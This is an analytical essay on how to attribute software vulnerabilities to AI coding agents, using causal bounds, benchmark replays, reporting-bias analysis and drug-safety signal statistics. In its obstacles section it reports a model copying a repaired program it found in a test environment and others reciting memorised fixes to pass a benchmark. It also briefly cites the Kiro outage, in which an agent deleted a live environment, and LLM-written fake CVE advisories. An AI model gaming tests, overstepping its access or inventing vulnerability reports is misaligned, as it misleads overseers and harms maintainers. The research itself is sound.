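In an invented example, the tool writes the flaw in 20 of 50 runs, so p1 is 40 per cent, and developers working by hand write it 10 per cent of the time. If we could see both the tool's code and what a developer would have written instead on 100 occasions, we would expect the tool's code to be flawed on 40 of them and the developer's on ten. If those ten are all among the 40, the flaw would have existed anyway on ten occasions and exists only because of the tool on the other 30, so PC is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. If developers write the flaw 35 per cent of the time, the same calculation gives a PC of 5 ÷ 40, or 0.125, even though the tool's behaviour hasn't changed.

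The first assumption is that the two arms are comparable. The developers must have the same task, starting code and time, and their work must go through the same review. The second is that the tool never prevents the flaw, meaning that there is no occasion on which the developer would have written it and the tool did not. Without the second assumption, some or all of the developer's ten flaws could fall among the 60 occasions on which the tool wrote safe code. More of the tool's 40 flaws would then be due to the tool, possibly all of them. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, proved that PC must then lie between these bounds:

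max(0, (p1 − p0) ÷ p1) ≤ PC ≤ min(1, (1 − p0) ÷ p1)

So the simple formula gives the lowest possible value. PC is between 0.75 and 1 in the first example and between 0.125 and 1 in the second. The upper bound is below 1 only when p1 and p0 add up to more than 100 per cent. With rates of 80 and 50 per cent, for example, the two sets of flaws must overlap on at least 30 of every 100 occasions, so PC is at most 50 ÷ 80, or 0.625.

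According to Tian and Pearl, courts have often held a defendant responsible only if exposure more than doubled the risk, because the probability of causation (PC) is then above one half. Tian and Pearl call this rule conservative, since PC can be above one half even when the risk has not doubled.

When an investigator repeats a single task, the second assumption is very hard to believe. The tool's code varies at random from run to run, so it will sometimes be safe when the developer would have written the flaw. If the tool's mistakes are unrelated to the developer's, then in the first example the developer would have written the flaw on 10 per cent of the 40 occasions, the same rate as on any others. PC is then 1 − p0, which is 0.90 in the first example and 0.65 in the second. The true value is probably somewhat lower, because a developer who accepts flawed code from a tool may also be more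 likely than average to write it. A reasonable range is therefore 0.75 to 0.90 in the first example and 0.125 to 0.65 in the second.

These ranges ignore chance, which matters a lot with only 50 runs. Suppose the comparison arm contains 100 attempts.

| Flawed without the tool | PC by the formula | 95% confidence interval | PC if mistakes are unrelated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 of 100 | 0.75 | 0.51 to 0.87 | 0.90 |
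| 35 of 100 | 0.125 | 0 to 0.43 | 0.65 |

With ten times as many attempts in both arms, the intervals would shrink to 0.69 to 0.80 and 0 to 0.24. It is practical to run an agent another 450 times but not to collect another 900 attempts from developers, so the human arm will usually limit the precision. Even if the flaw never appears in 50 runs, the tool could still write it up to about 6 per cent of the time, and the original commit may have been one of those times.

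An average over many different tasks is a poor substitute for repeating the task in question. *Statistical inference for the probability of necessity for causal attribution* (Zhang, Wang and Miao, 2025) gives an example that can be restated for code. Suppose a tool writes a flaw in 40 per cent of file-handling tasks and people do so in 10 per cent, while in login tasks the tool does so in 10 per cent and people in 80 per cent. With equal numbers of each task, the overall flaw rate is 25 per cent for the tool and 45 per cent for people, so the formula for all tasks together gives a lower bound of zero for PC. But of every 50 flaws the tool writes, 40 are in file handling, and at least 30 of those would not have existed without the tool. PC is therefore at least 0.6 across the tool's flaws, even though using the tool reduces the total number of flaws.

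### Experiments that replay human mistakes

No published study seems to have run the whole protocol on a CVE linked to an AI tool, but several have tested AI tools in situations where a person had introduced a vulnerability.

In *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022) took 153 flawed C and C++ files, deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, and let Copilot continue. Copilot wrote the original flaw in 33.3 per cent of cases, the developers' later fix in 25.5 per cent and something else in the rest. Where its code matched neither version exactly, three programmers compared it with both without knowing which one was flawed. Asare and colleagues took only one suggestion per file, so they could not measure how often Copilot would repeat the flaw in any one file.

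SecureVibeBench, which Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) built for coding agents, is much closer to the protocol because it restores the project to the commit before the flaw. To find the commit that introduced the flaw, Chen and colleagues used SZZ and then ran a known attack, keeping a case only if the attack failed before the suspected commit, worked just after it and failed again after the fix. SZZ gave a usable candidate for 1,632 of 4,993 vulnerabilities, 254 of those passed the attack test, and further checks left 105 tasks. The best agent, SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote working code for 46.7 per cent of the tasks and working code with no sign of a security problem for 23.8 per cent.

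The other half of the working code did not necessarily contain the old flaw, because Chen and colleagues also counted new warnings from a code scanner. When they checked 120 pieces of flagged code by hand, about half of the warnings were false. Nearly half of the tasks involved heap overflows, where a program writes past the end of a block of memory. On those tasks, only about 10 per cent of attempts produced working code with the original flaw.

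Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, present SusVibes, a larger benchmark of 186 tasks in Python projects. They start from the version just before the fix and delete the whole feature, so the surrounding code may be years newer than the code in which the person made the mistake. SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 produced working code for 57 per cent of the tasks but code that was both working and secure for only 11.8 per cent, so about four in five of the working solutions were vulnerable.

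None of these experiments shows whether the tools are worse than people, because they include only tasks that a person got wrong. Suppose 20 per cent of programmers would make a certain mistake. If the original programmer made it, the task can enter the benchmark, where the human success rate looks like 0 per cent. Asare and colleagues concluded that Copilot is not as bad as human developers because it avoided many of the original flaws, but a second group of developers would have avoided many of them too. The benchmarks estimate p1, but estimating p0 would require giving the same tasks to new developers. The benchmarks are fairer for comparing tools with each other, provided that no tool has been exposed to the answers.

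### When the surrounding code is already flawed

Coding agents read a project before they add to it, so they may copy its mistakes. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* by keeping the task the same and changing only the security of similar code elsewhere in the project.

Researchers took 20 known memory-safety flaws from five C and C++ projects, removed the code around each flaw and asked agents to rewrite it from a short description. One task was to write code that builds a file path in OpenSC, a set of tools for smart cards. Another OpenSC file contained similar code, which checked that the path would fit in memory in one version of the project but not in the other. GPT-5.6 Sol read that file in both versions and included the check only when the file had it.

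Each agent did each task five times in each version, for 100 runs per version. A run succeeded if the project could be built and the known attack failed. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in 91 per cent of runs with safe surroundings and 42 per cent with flawed ones. The gap averaged 35.4 percentage points across five models and was at least 25 points for each.

Sun and colleagues also had three of the models write 96 complete web applications next to other applications that the task did not require. Compared with having no other applications nearby, insecure ones lowered the success rate by 3.4 points and secure ones raised it by 4.4. The effect is much smaller here, probably because the agents could do the work without reading the other code.

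The same formula applies here, with flawed surrounding code rather than the tool as the suspected cause. GPT-5.6 Sol failed in 58 per cent of runs when the surrounding code was flawed and 9 per cent when it was safe, so at least 84 per cent of the failures with flawed code (0.49 ÷ 0.58) would not have happened if that code had been safe. The figure is approximate because the failures include code that did not build and runs that took too long, and because the 100 runs cover only 20 tasks.

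The tool may account for more than the other 16 per cent, because a flaw can need both the bad example and an author who copies it. Sun and colleagues did not test people, so the rates below are invented.

| Flaw rate | Flawed surroundings | Safe surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| AI tool | 60% | 10% |
| Developer | 30% | 5% |

For a flaw that the tool wrote in a flawed project, the formula gives 0.83 for the surrounding code (60 against 10) and 0.50 for the tool (60 against 30). These add up to more than 1 because replacing either one could have prevented the same flaw. An investigator should leave the flawed surrounding code in place for both arms to find out whether a developer would have done better, or repair it first to find out how the tool behaves in a sound project.

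The prompt can also be a cause. When Sun and colleagues added a sentence asking for good security practice, GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate in the flawed projects rose from 42 to 68 per cent. So at least 45 per cent of its failures there would not have happened if the user had asked for secure code. When the researchers instead asked the model to follow the project's style, the gap in its success rate between safe and flawed projects grew from 49 to 55 percentage points.

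Three of the agents also had to review and explain their flawed code. They recognised the flaw in 69.9 per cent of cases and said in 76.5 per cent that they had followed similar code elsewhere. An agent could invent such an explanation afterwards, but changing only that other code changed the results, which supports the explanation. The agents' ability to recognise the flaw also makes it harder to excuse the tool for following a bad example in the project.

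In the OpenClaw case, the old built-in code set no such bad example, though the plugin's own repository might have.

### Obstacles to a faithful replay

The most serious obstacle is that companies withdraw old models, leaving only their successors to test. Endor Labs' *Two new models tested two key takeaways* reports that two new models raised the "conditional rate" from roughly 30 to 42 per cent. This rate is apparently the share of working solutions that are also secure. A successor's results are therefore weak evidence about the model that wrote the flaw.

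A newer model may also have seen the fix during training. Compagna (2026), in *Recall, not reasoning*, reviewed Endor Labs' runs of SusVibes and confirmed 182 cases of what he calls cheating. In 137 of them, the model had apparently remembered the published fix, sometimes reproducing long comments word for word or giving a CVE number the task had not mentioned. In another case, Claude Opus 4.8 found a repaired copy of the program in the project's test environment and copied its code. After Compagna corrected for cheating and scoring errors, that model's secure rate in Claude Code fell from 23.5 to 14.5 per cent.

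If the model has memorised the fix, p1 will be lower in a replay and the tool will look less responsible than it was. It is unclear how common this is. Shen and colleagues found that 25 per cent of agents' repairs closely resembled the developers' own, but some fixes are so simple that two programmers would write them the same way. *BenchChecker* (2026) cites security benchmarks on which results differed little between flaws older and newer than the model's training data.

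Researchers can disguise the code so that a model is less likely to recognise it. *A.S.E* (Lian, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made 80 variants of 40 tasks by renaming parts of the code and rearranging its logic. But the Mongoose example suggests that even small changes such as these can alter what an agent does, so a disguised task is no longer an exact replay. Using the original model is better, if it is still available, because its training ended before anyone committed the flaw and so it can't have learned the later fix. Investigators should therefore run the test soon after they find a flaw, while they can still use the model.

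Prompts also get lost, because Git does not store them. Chen and colleagues had a language model write new task descriptions from the commit message, the code change and any related discussion, and told it to leave out anything about security. This is sensible for a benchmark, but a tidy 200-word description may be very different from what a developer typed, and it could leave out the instruction that caused the flaw. Without the original prompt, an investigator should try several plausible ones and report the range of results.

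Finally, a replay shows what the tool writes before a developer edits it, whereas the commit includes those edits. If the developer introduced the flaw by deleting a check the tool had written, the tool was not at fault, and the flaw may not appear in any of the 50 runs. If developers usually notice and correct the flaw, the replay will overstate how often it reaches a finished program. Randomised trials with developers can include this editing and review.

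## How reporting shapes what the databases contain

Investigators can replay a task or fill in a causality scale only for flaws that somebody has found, published and linked to an AI tool. Most flaws never get that far, and the share that does can change quickly. The expected number of AI-caused flaws in a database is a product of five factors:

recorded cases = amount of AI code × flaws per unit of code × chance of discovery × chance of publication × chance that someone recognises the tool's part

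Here, "flaws" means those the tool caused, and each probability applies to the flaws that passed the previous step. Only the number of flaws per unit describes how safe the code is.

Infosecurity Magazine reported that the Georgia Tech tracker's monthly count rose from six in January 2026 to 35 in March. That rise could reflect changes in how flaws are found and reported as well as in how many exist. As an invented example, suppose AI tools wrote a million commits in January with six flaws per 1,000 commits, or 6,000 flaws. People discovered 10 per cent of these (600), published 10 per cent of those (60) and recognised the tool's part in 10 per cent of the published ones (six). An increase in any one of these factors could bring the count to 35.

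| Factor that changes | January | March |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of AI code | 1 million commits | 5.8 million commits |
| Flaws per 1,000 commits | 6 | 35 |
| Chance of discovery | 10% | 58% |
| Chance of publication | 10% | 58% |
| Chance of recognition | 10% | 58% |

A moderate rise in all five factors is a more plausible explanation than the tools' code becoming almost six times worse in two months. If each factor grew by 42 per cent, the count would go from six to 35, because 1.42 to the fifth power is about 5.8. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the increase if the cases are independent, but they often aren't, since one researcher who examines one project closely can report dozens of flaws in a week.

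The equation covers only cases that belong in the database. The total also includes duplicates, flaws that someone wrongly linked to AI, and reports of flaws that don't exist.

### Biases that drug safety researchers have measured

Doctors and patients report only a small share of harmful drug reactions, even severe ones. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a study of 674 Canadian cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction. Only 4 per cent reached the national monitoring programme.

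Under-reporting is surely common in software too. A company that finds a flaw in its own internal program can fix it without telling anyone. A website such as Moltbook has no version for users to install, so there is little reason to request a CVE number for a flaw in it. Much of the code that beginners produce with AI tools is probably for internal programs or websites, and a tracker that works from public advisories will miss flaws in such code.

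Yearly counts would still be comparable if the reported share stayed at 4 per cent, but a rise to 8 per cent would double the count while 92 per cent of cases still went unreported. A change in the rules can raise the share. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* links the growth of the European Union's database mainly to reports of non-serious reactions from patients and other laypeople, which increased after a change in the law. Software reporting has changed in a similar way. GitHub lets project owners turn on a private channel for vulnerability reports, and more than 1.7 million projects had done so by the time GitHub published *Inside the Advisory Database and what happens when vulnerability volume breaks records* (2026).

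Publicity can also change the number of reports within weeks. MacKrill, Gamble and Petrie (2020), in *The Effect of Television and Print News Stories on the Nocebo Responding*, studied an antidepressant in New Zealand after the government moved 45,000 patients to a different generic version. Before any news coverage, the national monitoring centre received six reports a month about the drug. During four months when television news ran stories about patients who felt worse, it received an average of 79 a month. Reports of suicidal thoughts, which the stories mentioned, rose from 0.4 to 24 a month. After the coverage ended, the total returned to about its earlier level.

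MacKrill and colleagues attribute the rise to the nocebo effect, in which people who expect side effects feel them, or blame the drug for common symptoms. Some of the extra reports may therefore describe real symptoms that the news caused. News coverage can't create a flaw in a program, but it can raise all three chances in the equation. More people search a program that is in the news, they get more credit for publishing what they find, and readers are quicker to ask whether AI wrote the code.

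OpenClaw may be an example of how attention skews a vulnerability database, since it probably had unusually large amounts of AI code and unusually many people looking for flaws in it. Attention can skew drug databases too. According to *Monitoring Adverse Drug Events in Web Forums*, 1,372 of the 1,544 patient reports that a centre in Nice reviewed in 2017 concerned one thyroid drug, Levothyrox, whose new formula was in the news.

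Duplicates inflate the counts as well. Janiczak, Tanveer and colleagues (2025), in *An Evaluation of Duplicate Adverse Event Reports Characteristics*, checked 2,297 reports to the US drug regulator by hand and found that 901 of them, or 39 per cent, belonged to 237 sets of duplicates. The 2,297 reports therefore described only 1,633 separate cases. The share of duplicates ranged from zero to 94 per cent across the 12 drug reviews that supplied the reports, and the sample was not random, so 39 per cent is not an estimate for the whole database. *Navigating duplication in pharmacovigilance databases* gives a share of 2.5 per cent for the World Health Organization's database from 2000 to 2010. Duplicates are hard to find automatically because the copies differ. Only 39 of the 237 sets contained reports that all matched on seven basic items, such as age, sex and the drugs involved.

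One software flaw often has both a GitHub advisory and a CVE entry, as the OpenClaw plugin's flaw did. The two records usually list each other's identifiers, so a program can merge them. Duplicates are harder to merge when code has been copied. If an AI agent writes a flawed function and three other projects copy it, one mistake may produce four advisories. Someone judging the tool should count these as one flaw, although someone installing the fixes needs to count all four.

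Drug safety researchers have had little success separating such effects after the fact. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents*, which covers 20,854 German reports, calls it impossible to determine how much each effect contributes. Software researchers can do somewhat better because some of the steps leave public records.

### The surge in advisories

GitHub's staff check many of the advisories in its database and mark them as reviewed. *Agents on the Patch Path* counted 10,492 reviewed advisories published in 2026 up to 23 September, compared with 3,376 to 3,693 a year from 2023 to 2025. At that rate, the total for 2026 would be about 14,400, roughly four times the annual totals for those earlier years. OpenClaw had the most advisories of any project, but its 629 were only 6 per cent of the 2026 count, so most of the increase came from other projects.

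The number of incoming reports grew even faster. GitHub received about 550 private vulnerability reports a week in January 2026 and more than 3,000 a week for most of May. That 5.5-fold increase is close to the 5.8-fold rise in the tracker's cases, although it took four months rather than two. Requests to GitHub for CVE numbers reached almost 4,000 in May, nearly ten times as many as a year earlier. GitHub granted between 91 and 94 per cent of requests throughout, so the additional ones don't seem to have been mostly junk.

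The increase in reviewed advisories could explain some of the tracker's rise. No month in 2025 had more than 422 reviewed advisories, while each month from March to July 2026 had at least 1,366. If January 2026 was like the busiest month of 2025, the number of advisories grew at least 3.2-fold by March. If the share of AI cases stayed the same, that growth alone would, as a rough estimate, have raised the tracker's count from six to about 19. The actual count was 35 in just the first 20 days of March, so a good part of the rise must come from something else, such as more AI code, more signatures or a better verifier.

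The surge is not purely a change in reporting, though. If AI tools led people to publish far more code, there would be more flaws to report, and some of the new advisories would result from AI-written code. Better searching would instead find flaws in code of every age. Researchers could distinguish the two explanations by tracing a random sample of the new advisories to the commits that introduced the flaws and comparing the dates. Nobody seems to have published such a comparison.

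A monthly count also depends on how fast GitHub's staff review advisories. For advisories that began in a project's own repository, the median wait for review grew from 0.4 days in January to 41.4 days in September, so many flaws that projects disclosed in late summer are missing from the 10,492. The total also depends on how many old vulnerabilities GitHub adds to the database. GitHub added fewer of them in 2025, and the number of reviewed advisories fell to 4,101, the lowest in four years, even though newly reported vulnerabilities grew by 19 per cent, according to daily.dev's *A year of open source vulnerability trends*, a summary of GitHub's figures. *Agents on the Patch Path* gives figures lower than 4,101 for 2025 and each of the two years before it, perhaps because the two counts assign advisories to years by different dates.

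Truesec, a security company, points out that the number of vulnerabilities known to be under attack has not risen along with the number reported. This suggests that the surge comes more from reporting than from greater danger, but the evidence is weak because attackers use only a small fraction of all vulnerabilities and defenders don't notice every attack.

### When AI helped with the fix

Advisories usually link to the commit that fixed a flaw, so searching the linked commits for the names of AI tools does not show which flaws AI caused. *Agents on the Patch Path* ran a careful version of this search and found 448 advisories with a linked commit that directly credits an AI agent. That is almost six times the tracker's 78 cases from March, but it is not evidence that an agent caused any of the flaws. Claude appears in 306 of the 448, so treating the results as a count of AI-caused flaws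 would also make Claude seem by far the most dangerous tool.

The trend would be just as misleading. These cases, together with 21 advisories whose linked commit only added instructions or settings for an agent, made up at most 1.1 per cent of any month's advisories before December 2025, but between 6.4 and 9.9 per cent in each month from July to September 2026. A reader who took them for flaws caused by AI would conclude that the danger was growing rapidly, when the most likely explanation is that developers were using agents for more of their repairs.

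Some of the 448 commits are also not fixes. Advisories can link to tests, releases or copies of a fix for older versions, and the researchers did not sort the commits by role. They checked the names by hand and removed 29 advisories in which "Devin" was a human contributor, not the AI agent. One person accounted for 28 of them.

An AI tool can introduce a flaw, find it, or write the advisory about it. A database that records only "AI involved" would not distinguish these cases.

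### Invented vulnerabilities

In late July 2026, a new GitHub account published a batch of advisories about SQLite, a database program built into many applications, and several other projects. Berger (2026), in *SQLite Critical CVEs or LLM Slopes*, reports that the security company JFrog examined 55 advisories from this account and found that 54 were invented. The remaining one described a real bug, but nobody had verified the details in its CVE entry.

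JFrog tested six of the SQLite cases in detail by reading the source code and running the supposed attacks on the official program, and none of the attacks worked. One advisory placed a flaw at lines 3555 and 3575 of a file that had only 2,706 lines in the version concerned. Another attributed the flaw to a function that SQLite's developers did not write until two years after that version. Berger concludes that a language model wrote the advisories. A commercial detector of AI text also classified them as AI-generated, but the missing code is much better evidence that the flaws were invented than any detector result could be.

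The invented flaws still received severity scores of up to 9.8 out of 10 in official databases. Berger explains that anyone can submit a vulnerability through a public form run by MITRE, the organisation that manages the CVE catalogue, and that nobody has to reproduce the flaw. Less than five hours after Nair (2026) opened a Red Hat bug report, a commenter who had looked at the code called two of the entries "completely bogus". Coopersmith (2026), in *Rejected CVE reports against SQLite, libraw, ESP32-audioI2S*, noted that MITRE seemed to have rejected the whole batch on the day JFrog published its analysis.

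Two people who downloaded the CVE catalogue a few days apart could therefore get different totals, so a study should give the date of its data and check later for rejected entries. Invented flaws probably have little effect on a tracker like Georgia Tech's, because they have no real fix to trace. They would still add to the number of advisories scanned and make the AI-linked share look slightly lower. A count based on keywords is more easily distorted, since news about "AI-generated CVEs" can refer to flaws in AI-written code or to reports that AI made up.

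### How delay distorts the count

A vulnerability can stay hidden for years, so the flaws that surface this month come from code of many different ages. The equation for a single month therefore needs a sum:

recorded cases this month = (sum over all past months of flaws written in that month × chance that a flaw of that age surfaces now) × chance of publication × chance of recognition

This sum can rise steeply even when nothing about the tools or their users changes. Suppose AI tools introduce 100 flaws every month, each hidden flaw has a 2 per cent chance of surfacing in any month, and every flaw that surfaces is recorded in the database with its AI origin. The database will gain two cases in the first month, 11 in the sixth and about 22 in the twelfth, because hidden flaws accumulate. The tracker's coverage began in May 2025, soon after coding agents came into wide use, so some of the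 rise in its count probably comes from this accumulation.

Delay has the opposite effect on a comparison between AI-written and older code. If 2 per cent of the remaining flaws surface each month, 11 per cent surface within six months and 70 per cent within five years. Five-year-old human code would then have about six times as many known flaws per line as six-month-old AI-written code, even if the two were equally safe. AI-written code can therefore wrongly appear to be getting more dangerous in the monthly counts and wrongly appear safer than human code in the totals.

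AI-driven bug hunting shortens the time before flaws are found. By the twelfth month of the example, nearly 1,100 flaws are hidden. If new search tools raise the monthly chance of discovery from 2 to 6 per cent, the number found that month rises from 22 to 65, even though the code has not changed. The comparison with older code becomes fairer but is still far from fair, because 31 per cent of flaws are now found within six months and 98 per cent within five years, so the older code has about three times as many known flaws.

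According to Voss, who writes about software on a personal website, the April 2026 release of version 3.53.0 of SQLite, a mature project, led to a rush of bug reports from people using AI. The developers published three further releases to deal with them, and by August the reports had become fewer and less important. This temporary peak suggests that people were working through old flaws, because if new code had become persistently worse, the number of reports would have stayed high. Bug hunting can also keep flaws out of the databases, since a flaw that is fixed before it reaches users needs no CVE. An AI agent found one such flaw in SQLite, and the developers fixed it before any release contained it.

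The best remedy is to compare code of the same age. Researchers could take AI-written and other commits from the same month and count only the flaws that surface within a fixed period, for example six months, of each commit. Both groups would then get the same amount of time and the same search tools, though not necessarily the same attention. This method covers only flaws that are quick to find. The OpenClaw plugin's path traversal became public 16 days after the commit, but a subtle error in cryptographic code might take years to surface, so a six-month comparison could miss the most serious flaws an AI tool tends to introduce.

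### Incident databases built on news reports

The AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone, and the OECD's monitor rely mostly on news reports. Outages and breaches are easier to notice than hidden flaws, but a journalist must also learn that an AI tool was involved and decide that the story is worth telling. The Kiro outage is in the OECD monitor because people familiar with it talked to the Financial Times. If an engineer had deleted the same environment by hand, newspapers would probably have ignored it, and no AI incident database would have listed it. These databases therefore have no comparison group of incidents that didn't involve AI, and they overrepresent famous companies and surprising stories.

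*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, April 2026) tested how well such news-based counts follow events. It used self-driving cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days and their mileage every year. Since 2019, the AI Incident Database had listed between zero and four self-driving incidents a month, while California's register had up to 22 collisions. The correlation between the two monthly series was only 0.123, and shifting one series by up to six months to allow for late reports did not raise it much.

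The mismatch arises partly because the two sources cover different incidents. The database's 75 incidents include some outside California and some involving Teslas with a human supervisor, while the state's register includes many collisions too minor for the news. Even so, the news-based series would have been almost no help in judging whether collisions were becoming more frequent.

Abraham and colleagues also show why incident counts should be adjusted for exposure, in this case miles driven. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the number of listed incidents per month stayed nearly flat, while the number per million miles fell. They conclude that the growth in driving, rather than worsening safety, accounts for the incidents. But the fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274), so the data are also compatible with no change in safety.

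Their remedy comes from the monitoring of epidemics, where officials have to act on incomplete case counts. It has four steps:

1. Estimate how long reports take to arrive, and correct the latest months for incidents that are still missing. For self-driving cars the average delay was 170 days.
2. Divide the count by a measure of use, such as miles driven.
3. Adjust for public attention, for example with data on Google searches.
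4. Have experts use the result, and what they know about the technology, to place the type of incident in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated".

The experts are necessary because the statistics failed without them. Abraham and colleagues assigned a phase to each month twice, once from the news-based incident data and once from the official collision data. The two agreed in 15.3 per cent of months, compared with 9.7 per cent expected by chance. The kappa was 0.06, far below the lowest kappa among the causality scales for drugs.

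It is unclear how much better experts would do. Abraham and colleagues read the incident reports themselves instead of convening an independent panel, and they picked out events they presumably already knew about, such as the arrival and departure of the robotaxi company Cruise. They acknowledge that this reveals changes in how many cars were on the road, not in how safe the cars were. A fair test would be to give the reports to people who have not seen the official data and compare their judgements with that data.

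The choice of phase can also depend on who makes it. For deepfakes, the six-phase rules led to the label "endemic mitigated", which implies that countermeasures are working. Abraham and colleagues chose "endemic unmitigated" instead, because they knew of no measure that had broadly reduced the risk. Their choice may well be right, but it did not come from the counts, and the two labels call for different policies.

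For many kinds of AI, the hardest step is measuring use. For deepfakes, Abraham and colleagues had to use the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked eight popular programs, which is a poor measure of how often anyone used them to commit fraud. For coding agents, signed commits are a rough measure of how much code the tools write. To judge the risk of outages like Kiro's, researchers would need to know how many times engineers let an agent change a live system. Amazon could probably count these for its own tools, but outsiders can't.

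## Testing whether some flaws are over-represented in AI-written code

Researchers need a count of how much code AI tools write to measure how often the tools introduce vulnerabilities, but they can compare the kinds of vulnerability without one. If path traversal makes up a larger share of the flaws in AI-written code than of the flaws in other code, the tools may be unusually prone to that mistake. Drug safety researchers have made similar comparisons, called disproportionality analysis, since the 1990s, because databases of side-effect reports don't show how many patients took each drug.

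### From a table to a ratio

Drug safety researchers sort side-effect reports into a two-by-two table. The rows separate reports about one medicine from reports about all others, and the columns separate one side effect from the rest. For software, each entry would be a vulnerability that someone has traced to the commit that introduced it. The rows would separate AI-signed commits from other commits, and the columns would separate one CWE category from the rest.

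| Introducing commit | Path traversal | All other flaws | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-signed | a = 12 | b = 88 | 100 |
| Other | c = 95 | d = 1,805 | 1,900 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the share of path traversal in the first row by its share in the second:

PRR = [a ÷ (a + b)] ÷ [c ÷ (c + d)] = 12% ÷ 5% = 2.4

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) does the same with odds, meaning the number of path traversal flaws for each flaw of another type:

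ROR = (a ÷ b) ÷ (c ÷ d) = (12 ÷ 88) ÷ (95 ÷ 1,805) = 2.59

The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ROR has these limits:

e^(ln ROR ± 1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))

The interval here is 1.37 to 4.90. It excludes 1, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, provided the cases are independent.

*Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) tried the PRR on British reports about 15 newly marketed drugs. A result counted as a signal if there were at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2, and a chi-squared value of at least 4, which roughly corresponds to the usual 5 per cent significance level. The path traversal example meets all three criteria, with a chi-squared value of 7.9. The study found 481 signals. On further evaluation, 70 per cent were known side effects, 13 per cent were probably due to the patient's disease,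 and 17 per cent, or about 80, needed more investigation. The known side effects show that the method picks up real reactions.

For software, missing signatures dilute the PRR just as they dilute a comparison of flaw rates. If AI wrote 30 per cent of the flaws in the second row, and its signed and unsigned code had a similar mix of flaws, a true PRR of 2.4 would be measured as 1.7.

### Small counts and the usual thresholds

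A PRR based on a few cases can be very large by chance. If only two of the 2,000 flaws in the example were of some rare type, and one of them had an AI signature, the PRR would be 19, but it would depend on that single AI-signed case. Bayesian methods reduce this problem by shrinking extreme results towards the value expected if there were no association, and they shrink them more when there are fewer cases.

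Bate, Lindquist and Edwards (1998), in *A Bayesian neural network method for adverse drug reaction signal generation*, introduced the first of these methods for the World Health Organization's database. Its measure, the information component (IC), compares the number of cases observed with the number expected if rows and columns were unrelated. The expected number is the row total times the column total, divided by the total of the whole table. *A systemic pharmacovigilance assessment of ophthalmic atropine*, a recent study of an eye medicine, uses a simple version that adds a half to both numbers:

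IC = log2[(observed + 0.5) ÷ (expected + 0.5)]

lower limit (IC025) = IC − 3.3 × (observed + 0.5)^−0.5 − 2 × (observed + 0.5)^−1.5

An IC of 0 means that the observed number of cases matches the expected number, and an IC of 1 means that there are about twice as many cases as expected. For the rare flaw, the expected number is 100 × 2 ÷ 2,000, or 0.1, so the one observed case is ten times the expected number. Adding 0.5 to both numbers reduces the ratio to 2.5, which gives an IC of 1.32. The lower limit is −2.46, far below zero, so the case does not count as a signal. For path traversal, the expected number is 5.35 and the IC is 1.10. The lower limit is 0.12, just above zero, so path traversal counts as a signal.

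*Bayesian data mining in large frequency tables* (1999) took a different approach for the database of the US drug regulator, the FDA, where most combinations of a drug and an event had no reports or only one. The method uses the whole table to estimate how much the ratio of observed to expected cases usually varies between combinations, then combines this estimate with the count for each combination. According to *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (2026), the model assumes that these ratios come from a mixture of two distributions, which allows for a group of true signals among many combinations with no association. The result for each combination is a adjusted ratio called the empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM), and EB05 is the lower limit of its 90 per cent interval. In an example from an FDA white paper, a ratio of 10,000 based on a single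 report shrinks to an EBGM close to 1.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual thresholds.

| Measure | Usual threshold for a signal |
|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with chi-squared of at least 4 and at least three cases |
| ROR | Lower 95% limit above 1, with at least three cases |
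| IC | Lower 95% limit above 0 |
| EBGM | Lower 90% limit (EB05) of at least 2 |

These thresholds are conventions, and researchers vary them. *Real-world pharmacovigilance of drug-related bone metabolism disorders* requires a PRR and an ROR of at least 3, while *Pharmacovigilance profiles of three generations of mineralocorticoid receptor antagonists* accepts a signal only if all four measures agree. Because the four measures are calculated from the same table, they share any bias in the reports and do not count as four independent pieces of evidence.

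The thresholds also don't protect against the false signals that come from testing many combinations. *A Nonparametric Bayesian Local-Global Model for Enhanced Adverse Event Signal Detection* (2025) notes that the IC's threshold of zero doesn't necessarily control the share of false signals. The same problem would arise with code. Schreiber and Tippe found 77 types of weakness in files that credit one of four AI tools, which makes 308 combinations of a tool and a weakness. If the tools did not differ, about 2.5 per cent of the confidence intervals would still lie entirely above 1 by chance, giving up to eight false signals. Researchers should choose the categories before seeing the results and adjust the threshold for the number of tests.

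### Are AI-linked flaws easier to reach over a network?

*AI Code in the Wild* contains the closest thing to a published example. Wang and colleagues compared the "attack vector" of flaws they attributed to AI with that of flaws they attributed to people. The attack vector is the part of a vulnerability's official severity score that records how an attacker can reach the flaw.

| Attributed to | Reachable over a network | Not reachable over a network |
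|---|---|---|
| AI | 86.8% | 13.2% |
| People | 80.8% | 19.2% |

The PRR is 86.8 ÷ 80.8, or 1.07. The ROR is (86.8 ÷ 13.2) ÷ (80.8 ÷ 19.2), or 1.56. One could therefore describe the same result as a 7 per cent or a 56 per cent difference.

The two ratios are far apart because network flaws are so common. A rise from 80.8 to 86.8 per cent is small compared with 80.8, but it removes almost a third of the flaws in the other column. The ROR combines both changes:

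ROR = PRR × (19.2 ÷ 13.2) = 1.07 × 1.45 = 1.56

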